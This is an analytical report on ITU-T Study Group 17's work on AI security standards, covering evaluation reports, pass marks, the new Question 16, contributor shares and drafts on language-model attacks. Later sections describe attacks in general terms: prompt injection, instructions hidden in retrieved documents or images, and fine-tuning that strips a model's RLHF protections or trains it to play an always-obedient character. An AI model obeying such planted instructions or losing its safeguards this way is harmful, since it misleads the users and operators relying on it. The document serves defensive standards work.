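### Three texts on testing

SG17's main work on testing is XSTR.se-AI, a Technical Report that it agreed to at its December 2025 meeting. ITU-T's *Security Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Technology in ICT* (2024) lists China, Alibaba, China Mobile and Soonchunhyang University as supporters. China Mobile's *4th Revised baseline text for draft technical report ITU-T XSTR.se-ai* (2025) was the last draft submitted before the meeting.

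The report divides evaluation into three dimensions: data, model and environment. Each has its own indicators, which are properties that a tester measures or checks. The public outline does not list them, but a data indicator might be, for example, the share of training records with a known source. A model indicator might be the share of adversarial examples that the model classifies correctly. The environment probably means the software and hardware around the model, and an indicator for it might be the number of known but unfixed flaws.

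Scoring the dimensions separately is sensible because a single average would hide a serious weakness. A robust model is not secure if anyone can log in to its server and replace it, yet scores of 95, 95 and 20 out of 100 still average 70. According to the outline, practitioners can evaluate particular indicators of a particular component, so the editors seem to have avoided relying on a single average.

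They were less sure about methods. In March 2025, the summary stated that the report "presents" evaluation items and related methods. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, published before SG17 agreed to the report, says that the report "tries to give" them. The next project suggests that the methods were unfinished, though the difference may only be an editor's careful choice of words.

That project is X.seg-AI, a planned Recommendation that would turn the report's framework into guidelines. SG17 registered it in April 2026 with support from China Mobile, Alibaba and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. According to ITU-T's *Security evaluation guidelines for Artificial Intelligence technology in ICT* (2026), there is still no unified standard for evaluating AI security, and no clear methods. The summary of XSTR.se-AI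 described the same problem in almost the same words, so the report's sponsors still saw that problem after the report was finished.

The target for X.seg-AI is the first quarter of 2028. This is probably the target for determination, since X.2211's target of June 2026 was the month of its determination. Approval would then follow about half a year later.

The third text, XSTR.AI-GSB, gives guidelines on security benchmarks for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring method. Two Chinese organizations, CAICT and China Mobile, proposed the report in *Proposal on draft new work item Technical Report XSTR.AI-GSB* (2025), and SG17 agreed to it in June 2026, less than seven months later. By then, NICT, a Japanese research institute, had suggested changes in *Proposed amendments to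 draft Technical Report XSTR.AI-GSB* (2026).

Outside its security series, ITU-T already has a Recommendation on benchmarks for foundation models, *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025). It covers requirements and evaluation methods and is meant to allow fair comparisons between models, but its summary doesn't mention security. SG17 has started a report on testing AI agents, XSTR.sem-AIA, which ITU listed among the new projects of December 2025.

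Neither of the two finished reports on testing appears to be public. ITU does not keep all such reports secret, since it has published the threat analysis for connected devices that SG17 agreed to on the same day as XSTR.se-AI. For now, no metric or pass mark from SG17's work on AI security testing is available outside ITU.

### What a requirement is worth without a pass mark

An auditor can check some requirements without a metric. If a standard requires a company to record who changed its training data, the auditor can ask for the records. Requirements to authenticate users or delete a retired model can be checked in a similar way. A standard with only such requirements could still prevent many attacks, but a company might follow every rule and still have a model that is easy to fool.

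Requirements about results are harder to test. As with the robustness tests in the 2022 report, a rule that a model "shall resist adversarial examples" means little without a limit on how much the attacker may change. Adding a pass mark does not remove the need for that limit. Suppose the fraud filter blocks three fraudulent payments, and steps of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 per feature are just enough to bring their scores to zero. With a pass mark of "at least 60%", the filter passes a test with steps of 0.06 because it still blocks two of the three payments, but fails with steps of 0.15 because it blocks only one.

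Testers usually cannot calculate the smallest harmful change for a neural network, so they search for it with an attack program. A weak program finds fewer examples, which makes the model look better. A test method therefore also has to specify the attack, including how long it may run.

The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompt injections on a chatbot and none works. If the attempts are a random sample of the attacks the chatbot will face, the tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of such attacks would succeed. With 300 failed attempts, the figure falls to about 1%. Even the 1% estimate is optimistic, because real attackers do not choose at random and keep trying new wordings. Developers can also train their models to pass a fixed benchmark once its questions are public.

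The right pass mark depends on the use, since a film recommender can tolerate more errors than a car's braking system. SG17 could fix the method of measurement and leave the threshold to regulators or buyers in each sector, which would at least make vendors' results comparable. The evaluation guidelines, X.seg-AI, could set that method, but if SG17 approves X.2211 in January, the requirements will exist for about a year before the guidelines are determined. In the meantime, a buyer who wants proof of robustness will have to write the test into the contract, specifying the attack, the size of the change, the number of attempts and the required score.

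## Who drives the work, and where it has moved since 2025

The federated learning draft, X.2212, passed through four Questions before SG17 determined it. The first attempt at a standard on the subject was ITU's *Proposal for new work item on X.FML-SR* (2022), which China Telecom sent to Question 15 that April. X.2212 grew out of a second proposal to the same Question, ITU's *Proposal for new work item on X.srm-fml* (2024), which SG17 accepted on 1 March 2024. By September, ITU-T was listing the item under Question 1 with the comment "incubation queue". Incubation is apparently a trial period for new subjects. Question 15 was also discussing incubated items that year, which may explain why it had SG17's first report on threats to AI among its projects on quantum cryptography.

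By November 2025 the draft belonged to Question 7, on secure application services. China Information Communication Technologies Group and China Unicom submitted the *3th Revised baseline text on X.srm-fml* (ITU, 2025) to Question 7. In 2026 the item moved again, to the new Question 16. Despite these moves, the three editors from March 2024, Qiuli Mei, Xiongwei Jia and Jianing Chen, were still editors at determination.

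### A strategy and a new Question

At the meeting that accepted the federated learning item, SG17 also set up a correspondence group on AI security, which works between the main meetings. In April 2025 SG17 re-established the group to write a strategy. The group produced a Technical Report, XSTR.AISec, which covers both protecting AI and using AI for protection, according to ITU's *Artificial intelligence security standardization strategies* (2025). Jia was one of the report's six editors.

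SG17 had planned to agree to the report in September 2025, but in November Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Unicom were still submitting editorial changes, in ITU's *Revised text for XSTR.AISec* (2025). SG17 agreed to the report in December and closed the correspondence group. By then the three drafts now awaiting approval, X.2211, X.2212 and X.2213, were at least 21 months old, so the strategy came too late for SG17 to use it in deciding whether it needed them.

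Workload alone was a good reason to split Question 7. It took on 14 new items in April 2025, ten of them about AI, and 11 more in December, nearly all about AI. It was also responsible for password authentication, time stamps and digital payments. SG17's teams made progress on 68 items when they met in Geneva in spring 2026, and ITU counted 28 of them under Question 7.

SG17 decided to create Question 16 at its December 2025 meeting. ITU-T's advisory group, which oversees the study groups' programmes, adopted the text at its meeting of 26 to 30 January 2026. The secretariat then began consulting member states on 3 February, and ITU's *SG17 Content Week* (2026) gives 3 April as the closing date. On 27 April, ITU (2026) announced that every state that replied had approved, but it did not give the number of replies.

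Oscar Avellaneda, Xiongwei Jia and Jae Hoon Nah lead the new team as co-rapporteurs, and ITU also lists four associate rapporteurs. Jia helped write both the federated learning draft and the strategy before becoming co-rapporteur of the Question that now handles most such work.

Question 16 took over only part of SG17's work on machine-learning security. Its text excludes risks specific to big data, cloud computing, identity management, communication networks and distributed ledgers, because other Questions deal with those. Question 7 keeps the security of AI agents in applications such as online shopping and digital finance. SG17 started 71 items in June 2026. Of these, 18 went to Question 16 and another 14 with AI or machine learning in their titles went to five other Questions, so a company that follows only Question 16 would miss almost half of the new AI items.

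### Who sends in the texts

China and South Korea supply most of SG17's written contributions. The table uses ITU's figures for four meetings. The fractions probably come from dividing joint contributions among countries.

| Meeting | All | China | Korea | United Kingdom | United States | China and Korea together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 187 | 77 | 54 | 7 | 8 | 70% |
| April 2025 | 189 | 83 | 67 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 79% |
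| December 2025 | 221 | 84.5 | 75.5 | 9 | 4 | 72% |
| June 2026 | 221 | 72.6 | 78.3 | 18.5 | 1 | 68% |

In December 2025 China's share was 38% and Korea's was 34%. In June 2026 Korea led with 35% to China's 33%. These shares are calculated from the counts because ITU's June percentage for the Asia-Pacific region is wrong. ITU gives 83%, which was correct in December, but the June counts come to 78%.

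The figures cover everything SG17 does, from car security to quantum key distribution, so they don't show who writes the AI texts. The lists of supporters for those texts suggest a similar pattern, with Korean organizations supporting X.2211 and Chinese ones supporting X.2212, though there are exceptions, such as the Indian draft described below. Korea's science ministry, quoted in Telecompaper's *Korea advances AI and 6G security standards at ITU-T meeting*, said the country had won approval in June 2026 for 14 new projects on AI, 6G security and digital identity, which would be about a fifth of the 71.

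A country that submits a large share of contributions has influence over what SG17 drafts, but no extra weight when states decide whether to approve the drafts. Under TAP, a country that submits no contributions can still block a text.

### Language models and agents

The 2022 threat report dealt mainly with models that sort inputs into categories. Most of the newer items concern large language models or AI agents (programs in which a model plans and carries out tasks with other software). Seven of the 18 titles that Question 16 gained in June 2026 mention agents, and an eighth is about OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents. Nine of the 18 items were not new in June, since SG17 had provisionally accepted them in April under Question 7.

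Five of the newer drafts bear closely on attacks against models.

**X.AA-LLM**, a draft supported by India and its state telecom research centre, C-DOT, covers adversarial attacks on language models. Its title limits it to the metaverse and digital twins (virtual copies of physical systems, updated with sensor data), although a chatbot on a shopping site faces many of the same attacks. ITU's *Guidelines for Preventing and Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2025) lists planned measures that include checking text, voice and augmented-reality inputs, training on simulated attacks, restricting outputs and watching for unusual behaviour.

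The summary also states that a system should contain a compromised model in less than 50 milliseconds. Such numerical limits are rare in SG17's public texts on AI. The usefulness of this one depends on when the 50 milliseconds begin. If they begin at detection, a system could meet the limit even after an attack had gone unnoticed for a week. False alarms would also be disruptive, because no person can review an alarm in 50 milliseconds. A digital twin that processed a million inputs a day with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would isolate its own model 1,000 times a day.

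SG17 aimed to finish X.AA-LLM in the last quarter of 2026. In June the draft had only reached ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.AA-LLM* (2026), so that date looks optimistic.

**X.GenAI-FT** is about fine-tuning, in which a company trains a finished model further on a small set of its own examples. A few thousand examples can be enough, so each one has far more influence than a document in the original training data, and an attacker needs fewer of them. ITU's *Security guidelines for fine-tuning generative AI model* (2025) lists six threats. Three of them concern a model's built-in restrictions:

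- Harmful example demonstration, which usually means training the model on sample answers to dangerous requests.
- Identity shifting, or teaching it to play a character that always obeys.
- Removal of the protection that the developer added through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method based on people's ratings of answers.

The other three are supply-chain attacks, model skewing and bias amplification. In the first group, the attacker may be the customer who ordered the fine-tuning. The provider therefore has to check its customers' data, and should probably retest the restrictions after fine-tuning. The target date is March 2027.

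**X.sg-rag** deals with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. China Unicom and a subsidiary of the power company Huaneng proposed X.sg-rag. Power companies have a clear interest in the subject. If an attacker edits one page of a maintenance manual, an assistant asked how to isolate a transformer may repeat the false procedure or follow an instruction hidden on the page, even though nobody has touched the model or its training data.

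The 2022 report's advice to limit each user's share of the training data would not help much here. An attacker needs only one page that the search ranks highly, even if the collection has 100,000 others. Controlling who may edit documents and recording which passages the model received would be more useful. The search also has to enforce access rights, or an employee could learn the contents of a confidential file by asking about it.

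**X.sgMMFM** covers multimodal models, which accept images or sound as well as text. An attacker can write an instruction inside a picture, where a filter that checks only typed words will not find it.

**X.sr-mlaas** belongs to Question 8, the cloud team, and covers machine learning as a service, where customers rent models or the means to train them. Model extraction and membership inference are obvious dangers because both attacks use a model's answers, which the service sells. Question 16 has a separate draft, X.sr-AIapi, on the security of AI service interfaces. A limit on queries could reasonably go into either draft or into X.2211.

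SG17's working parties met in Chongqing from 7 to 11 September 2026 and had 137 contributions to consider (ITU, 2026). The sponsors of X.sg-rag submitted ITU's *1st revised baseline text for X.sg-rag* (2026), and the editors of X.sgMMFM posted a first revision of their draft. ITU (2026) lists the X.sgMMFM revision together with a paper by the co-rapporteurs on Question 16's "Vision for 2028 and Beyond". Both drafts are at an early stage compared with X.2212, which was on its third revision seven months before SG17 determined it.

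### Overlap inside and outside SG17

Several items cover nearly the same topics. X.2213 gives security guidelines for generative AI services. ITU's *Security Guidelines for Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Life Cycle* describes a Question 7 draft on the data of these systems, and ITU's *Requirements for guidelines for data interaction security* describes a Question 16 draft on data in their training and use. China Unicom supports all three. Question 16 also has an item on controlling the data of language models. Items on agents include X.S-AIA and X.S-AIAI.

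Some of this division may be useful, since a cloud provider and a hospital need different advice. But the rules make it easy to start an item and give members little reason to merge two. SG17 also has less time for each item. In June 2026 it started more items than in December but held at least a quarter fewer sessions, which ITU presents as a gain in efficiency. Question 16's tasks include a common terminology and a roadmap for AI security standards. A roadmap could reduce the overlap if SG17 used it to refuse or combine proposals. The strategy report did not have that effect, as SG17 accepted an even larger share of proposals at the next meeting.

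Duplication of other bodies' work is a related problem. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has a technical committee for securing AI, and ISO/IEC 27090 already covers most of the attacks in this report. In TelecomTV's *What's the point of the ITU in cybersecurity?*, the security analyst Patrick Donegan asked SG17's chair, Arnaud Taddei, how ITU's work complements ETSI's. Taddei called this "a key problem at the moment" and spoke of tension between standards bodies. He blamed the rapid arrival of generative AI, which led members of every organization to start proposing work without coordination.

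SG17 coordinates with other bodies mainly through liaison statements, which are formal letters. It prepared one for each of the 11 AI items that Question 7 accepted in April 2026. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet protocols, replied to a separate letter about AI agents, and ITU (2026) lists the reply under 1 September. These letters can prevent contradictions, but SG17 sends those about new items after it has decided to do the work.

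They also miss some obvious recipients. ITU announced X.AA-LLM to three ITU-T study groups and an ISO/IEC committee (*LS/o on new work item of X.AA-LLM*, 2025). This section mentions six drafts on generative AI and federated learning for which ITU publishes contacts, and only X.GenAI-FT lists ETSI's group. The text of Question 16 names ETSI's committee, NIST and four ISO/IEC committees as bodies to work with, so this may improve. X.2211 shows one sensible way to share the work, by adding detail to an ISO/IEC standard, provided it actually contains that detail.

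### Should a telecom body do this?

Donegan also asked why telecom organizations were setting AI security standards when companies outside telecom lead AI development. Taddei replied that operators had needed machine learning to automate their networks and now want agents to configure equipment and deal with customers. This is a good reason for operators to want standards, but it is less clear why they should write requirements for the companies that train the models.

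The United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made only one of the 221 contributions in June 2026. The count may miss American firms that work through foreign subsidiaries. Broadcom Europe, for example, supports X.GenAI-FT. China also has strong AI developers, but telecom operators and state bodies back more of the Chinese drafts described here than model developers do.

Taddei has tried to bring in more companies. ITU reported in December 2025 that Amazon, Thales, Cognizant and Zscaler had joined as Sector Members and that people from JP Morgan, AXA and State Street had attended. Taddei told Donegan that Google had begun proposing its first work items and had shared its AI security framework. The number of invited experts rose from 9 to 37 between April and December 2025, then fell to 20 in June. So far American contributions have fallen as membership has grown, though new members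 need time to become active.

Closed drafts make it harder for anyone else to fill the gap. ITU (2026) restricts even the determined text of X.2212 to account holders, whereas the IETF publishes its drafts openly. A researcher who can defeat a proposed defence cannot warn the editors without joining ITU, getting an invitation or knowing a member. States will therefore decide on X.2212 with little scrutiny from the people who study such attacks.

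Taddei said he had seen no geopolitical problems in SG17, and that delegates from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom had helped China establish AI work items because the proposals were good. X.GenAI-FT fits his account, since both a Chinese ministry and Broadcom Europe support it, though Taddei himself works for Broadcom. He also said China had asked him to promote SG17 in the West because it needed evidence that the standards were global.

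As an example of help in the other direction, he credited China with helping Western members on two formats for sharing information about cyberattacks, STIX and TAXII, despite objections to terms such as "threat actor" in a United Nations text. SG17 had already put off approving both drafts in March 2024, according to ITU, and it discontinued them in June 2026. ITU gave no reason, so the drafts may have failed for reasons unrelated to politics.

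Donegan asked whether anyone uses SG17's recent standards. He had never heard of anyone adopting X.1060, its guide to organizing a company's cyber defence. Taddei answered that Japan had deployed it widely, that about 30% of African countries had begun to adopt it and that some Nordic service providers used it. He gave no source for the 30%. He said Western companies were slower because they already had their own arrangements. Neither man cited a user of an SG17 text on attacks against AI. X.2211, X.2212 and X.2213 are still unapproved, so there is not yet a standard among them to adopt.
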